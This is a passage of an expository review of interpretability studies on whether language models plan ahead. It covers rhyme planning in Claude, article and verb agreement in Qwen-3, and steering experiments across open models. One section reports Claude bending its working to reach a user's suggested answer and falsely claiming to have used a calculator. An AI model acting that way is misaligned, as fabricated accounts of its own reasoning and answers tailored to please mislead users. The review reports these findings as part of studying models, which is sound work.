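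The 70 per cent figure covers only last words, so it doesn't show whether the rest of the line led up to them. Some of the printed lines do lead up to the last word well, such as "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". In another, a bot named Claude "tried to be helpful and green". One of the lines for "rabbit" ends on "hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

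The evidence that the rhyme shapes earlier words comes from the carrot couplet. The circuit for the word "like" contains the same "rabbit" features, which promote features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". Suppressing "rabbit" made Claude use a different connecting phrase that suited "habit". This is better evidence than the injections, because suppression removes features that Claude was already using.

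It is less clear how often Claude does this. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in about half of the poems they examined. Either their transcoder missed these features in some poems, or Claude doesn't always choose its rhyme in advance. They also say their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are the successes.

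### An answer suggested by the user

The other example comes from arithmetic. Claude had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and the user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude can't calculate that cosine directly, but it wrote 0.8 and carried on to the suggested answer. In the circuit, a feature for the suggested 4 and features for the coming multiplication by 5 combine to activate a feature for "4 divided by 5 is 0.8". Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or the division moved Claude away from 0.8.

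The 0.8 alone is weak evidence of working backwards, because the true cosine (in radians) is about 0.76. Stronger evidence is that when the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude changed its working to arrive at the new one. When a problem needed the square root of 0.64, which Claude can calculate, it took the square root of 64 to be 8 whatever answer was suggested. When Claude was given the cosine problem without a suggested answer, it claimed to have used a calculator, but the circuit contained no sign of any calculation.

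This example is closer than the rhyme to the puzzles in the earlier sections, since the prompt supplies the end and Claude has to find what comes before it, but it involves only one division. The circuit also doesn't show why Claude attended to the user's answer, because the method doesn't trace what causes attention.

### Two conditions for planning

Hanna and Ameisen used these observations to define planning by two conditions, both of which a model must meet. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word causes the model to write that word at least two tokens later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a context in which the word fits. Both conditions are causal, so decoding the word from the activations is not enough to establish either.

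Researchers tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, on tasks in which a later word determines the grammatical form of the word before it. Each model had to write the whole phrase, and the researchers checked whether the first word was right.

| Task | Example | Smallest model reliable on the rarer form |
|---|---|---|
| "a" or "an" | Someone who handles financial records is … (an accountant) | 14 billion |
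| "is" or "are" | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there … (is 1) | 8 billion |
| "el" or "la" | The Spanish article before a noun that fits a description | None |

In the first task, 353 of the 458 nouns take "a", so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77 per cent of the time. The two smallest models did this. Accuracy on the nouns that take "an" rose steadily through the middle sizes, and only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80 per cent of them right.

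In the dog problems, the smaller models could work out the right number but didn't use it to choose the verb one word earlier. They wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

In the model with 14 billion weights, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is" and fed features that promote "an". Hanna and Ameisen set such features to zero where the model had succeeded, which made "an" less likely, and multiplied them by five where it had failed, which made "an" more likely. Neither change had much effect on the probability of "a". The boost also worked on the middle-sized models, with 4 and 8 billion weights. These models had far fewer of the relevant features active when they failed than when they succeeded, so they seem to have a less reliable form of the same mechanism.

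Most of the effect of the "accountant" features on the output "an" passes through the features that promote the article. When the researchers boosted the "accountant" features while freezing all the others, the effect became much weaker. This counts against the simpler explanation that the vector for "accountant" happens to point directly towards "an". The model might also store "an accountant" as a single unit, but Hanna and Ameisen find this hard to believe for a phrase like "is 1 dog".

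### Little preparation in the couplets of Qwen-3

For longer distances, Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines on 43 topics, written by a larger Qwen-3 model, and had each of the five models add a second line. The largest of the five produced an exact rhyme about 60 per cent of the time, or 80 per cent if a matching vowel counted as a rhyme.

Feature circuits suggest that the larger models begin the second line with little preparation for the rhyme. A few words before the end, features that represent being near the end of a line of poetry activate and direct attention back to the end of the first line. Attention copies features for the sound there, such as "-ayed", which lead the model to a word such as "laid". Boosting the near-the-end features early in the second line made the models rhyme more than two words sooner, and suppressing them mostly stopped the models from rhyming.

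To test for forward planning, the researchers suppressed the sound features at the end of the first line and injected those from another couplet. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, a moderate success given that they rhymed only 60 per cent of the time without the intervention.

To test for backward planning, researchers compared the lines a model wrote with and without steering towards a new rhyme. They removed the last word of each line, kept steering towards the new rhyme, and had the model supply the missing word. If the steered line had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have reached it more often from that line than from the original. It reached the rhyme about equally often from both, so although steering had changed the words in the middle of the line, those changes didn't help the model reach the rhyme.

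The results for the two largest models leaned slightly towards backward planning, and a few of their circuits contained more promising evidence. A feature that promotes "night", for example, was active before the model wrote "in the". Hanna and Ameisen used such features to steer the models' continuations of 100 simple children's stories. The larger models more often built a phrase to fit the promoted word, such as "had a recurring dream". This effect depended on the strength of the steering, and the features appeared in only a small minority of couplets.

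Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning emerges late because it is hard to learn and ordinary training rarely requires it. Under teacher forcing, a model that wrongly predicts "a" still gets the correct "an" as input and can then easily predict "accountant". Bachmann and Nagarajan saw the same weakness in the star graph. Reinforcement learning might encourage planning, since the model has to continue from its own mistakes.

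### Twenty-three models and a different test

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights and concluded that implicit planning is universal among them. Their method needs no transcoder. For two rhyme sounds, such as "-ick" and "-ain", they compute

steering vector = 1.5 × (average activation for "-ain" lines − average activation for "-ick" lines)

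The averages come from 85 first lines per sound, taken at the last word or at the line break. The vector is added at one position in one layer, using the combination that works best for each model.

When the first line of a test couplet ended in "brick", Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, normally continued "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When steered towards the rhyme "-ain", it tended to end the line with "sun and rain" instead. In most models, steered lines had the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines had the correct one.

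To test for backward planning, the researchers remove the first line and give the model only the second line without its last word, here "And stood for years, enduring every". The model has to guess the missing word. Nothing in this prompt calls for a rhyme, so if the model still produces a word that rhymes with "brick" unusually often, the earlier words must have been leading to that rhyme. All 23 models produced the expected rhyme more often than chance, which the researchers estimated from how often other rhyme sounds turned up. Steered lines led to their new rhyme nearly as well as ordinary lines led to theirs.

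Maar and colleagues also asked the models questions whose answers take "a" or "an", such as "a whale" or "an elephant". Steering at the end of the question sometimes changed the noun, and it shifted the article to match in all 23 models.

A small test with Gemma 3 27B used questions about how many keys are left, where the answer begins "there is 1" or "there are 3". In one problem where the right answer was 3, steering with a vector made the model write "is" 93 per cent of the time and "1" 58 per cent of the time. The vector must have affected the number directly, not only through the verb, because the model never wrote "1" when the researchers put "is" into the prompt without steering.

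The evidence that models settle on a particular word is weaker. Steering towards "night" rather than "light" changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. The smaller model seems to carry forward mainly a sound, whereas Claude had active features for "rabbit" and "habit" before it started the line.

### Is the rhyme stored at the line break?

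In Claude, changing the planned rhyme word had an effect only at the line break. Maar and colleagues could steer the rhyme of every open model they tested from the last word of the first line, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

Gemma 3 27B also stood out in Ma and Rui's replacement test. Up to about layer 30 of its 62 layers, replacing the vector at the last word changed the rhyme. After that, replacing the vector at the line break changed it instead. They traced this shift to five attention heads. Replacing only what these heads carry from the last word to the line break changed the rhyme in 57 per cent of the lines, against 63 per cent for replacing the whole vector at the best layer. In their 13 other models, including Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the vector at the line break in every layer at once changed the rhyme in at most 7 per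 cent of lines.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce the Claude result on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights, using publicly available transcoders. The main tests used prompts that stopped just before the rhyme word, and steering had an effect only at or next to the end of the prompt. In a further test that gave the model more to plan, it had to write the whole fourth line of a poem while Jacopin injected features for a chosen word at the line break before it. In Gemma 2 2B, the injected word "around" became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but the intervention had almost no effect at the end of the line, where the rhyme belongs. This test covered three of the four models, one with two different transcoders. Across 8,640 lines, Jacopin found no set-up in which steering at the line break redirected the rhyme.

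On Gemma, 38 of the 720 steered lines ended on the injected rhyme sound, compared with 21 without steering, but many of these steered lines simply repeated "around". Among lines that didn't contain that word, the count fell from 17 without steering to zero with it.

Jacopin then tested the model without the transcoder, using pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line. Replacing one poem's line-break vector with the other's in every layer produced the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. The result covers only Gemma 2 2B, the one model that rhymed well enough for this test. The experiment also left the last word of the third line unchanged, so the model could still take its rhyme from there, as most of Ma and Rui's models do.

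Jacopin considers whether the models are too small, plan in a form that the features don't capture, or improvise. The replacement test is evidence against a hidden plan at the line break, but it can't distinguish between the other two explanations. These may amount to the same thing, since a model too small to plan has to improvise.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Models (billions of weights) | Intervention | Measure | Result |
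|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku (size unpublished) | Word features at the line break | Line ends on the injected word | 70 per cent |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 | Sound features at the end of the first line | Steered line makes the new rhyme easier | Little or no effect |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1 to 32 | Average difference at one position | Second line alone leads to the rhyme | Above chance in all |
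| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6 to 70 | Whole vector at one position | Line takes the new rhyme | Line break matters in one model |
| Jacopin | 4 models, 0.6 to 2.6 | Word features or whole vector at the line break | New rhyme becomes more likely | No effect |

The open-model studies largely agree that small models don't store a usable rhyme at the line break, and that size seems to matter within the Gemma families. Gemma 2 uses the line break at 9 billion weights but not at 2 billion, and Gemma 3 uses it at 27 billion but not at 12 billion. Size isn't enough, however, because Llama fails this test at 70 billion. Something in the design or training of Gemma, and presumably of Claude, must also contribute, but nobody has identified it.

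The claim that planning starts at a billion weights rests on different measures. Maar and colleagues count any shift in how often a model writes "a" or "an" under steering, while Hanna and Ameisen require the model to write "an" unaided in most of the cases that need it. Maar and colleagues also kept only questions that at least two of three fairly small models could answer, and gave two worked examples, one with each article. A model may therefore pass Maar and colleagues' test and fail Hanna and Ameisen's. Hanna and Ameisen's own boosts worked on models that were unreliable without them.

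The two couplet tests differ in a similar way. Hanna and Ameisen leave the first line in the prompt and keep steering, so the model already has a strong cue for the new rhyme and the words of the second line can add little. Maar and colleagues remove every cue except those words, so their test can detect even a small amount of help from them. But a model can beat chance by preparing one or two words before the end, as in "sun and rain". The most likely explanation for both results is that open models prepare for a rhyme only slightly, and late in the line.

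Maar and colleagues' findings in Gemma 2 9B fit this reading. Two attention heads accounted for 59 to 93 per cent of the effect of steering in four couplets. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they affect word choice at only a few positions, usually towards the end of the second line.

The position of the intervention also matters. In the earliest layers, the vector at the last word encodes little more than the word itself, so replacing it is almost the same as changing "fright" to "fear" in the prompt. A model that chose its rhyme only at the last moment would also respond to that change. Four of the five successful replacements at the last word that Ma and Rui show were in layers 0 to 2. Steering at this position therefore shows that the rhyme depends on the first line, as it must, but not that the model chose it early. Changing the rhyme by intervening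 at the line break is stronger evidence of an early choice, because the line break has no sound of its own.

The studies also chose features differently. Lindsey and colleagues traced back from a finished line, which leads to features that prepared for the rhyme. Jacopin used public transcoders that had no tool for this, and searched instead for features that promote a given word. Such features tend to make the model write the word at once, which explains why "around" kept coming first. Hanna and Ameisen's search for sound features also missed some, which may be why their steering changed fewer rhymes than Maar and colleagues' did.

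The same procedure can give very different results. In Jacopin's tests, the best steering strength varied from 1 to 25 between set-ups. In one model, changing a single injected feature increased the effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the starting probability, although the final probability was still below 1 per cent. A failure with one feature at one strength is therefore weak evidence that a model has no plan.

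### One step back from the end

Lindsey and colleagues describe both of their examples as working backwards from a goal and note that others call this backward chaining. The goal influences what comes before it, but unlike a star graph, neither example requires a second step back.

In the arithmetic problem, Claude goes from 4 to 0.8 in one division, and in the article task, the model goes from "accountant" to "an" in one step. The carrot couplet also needs only one backward step, even though the line has several words before the rhyme, because each of those words can draw directly on the "rabbit" features at the line break. Claude doesn't need to derive "starving" from "rabbit" and then "like a" from "starving".

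A longer version of the cosine problem could test whether a model works backwards through more than one step. Suppose the model has to multiply the cosine by 5 and then add 2, and the user suggests the answer 6. To write a cosine that gives 6, the model must first undo the addition to get 4, then undo the multiplication to get 0.8, before writing either step. The prompt doesn't contain the number 4, so researchers could look for a feature that represents it, replace that feature with one for 3, and check whether the model writes 0.6. None of these studies tried this. Models may be able to manage two steps, since GPT-5.4 did better than chance on star graphs with arms of seven links without writing out any steps, although that prompt listed every link.
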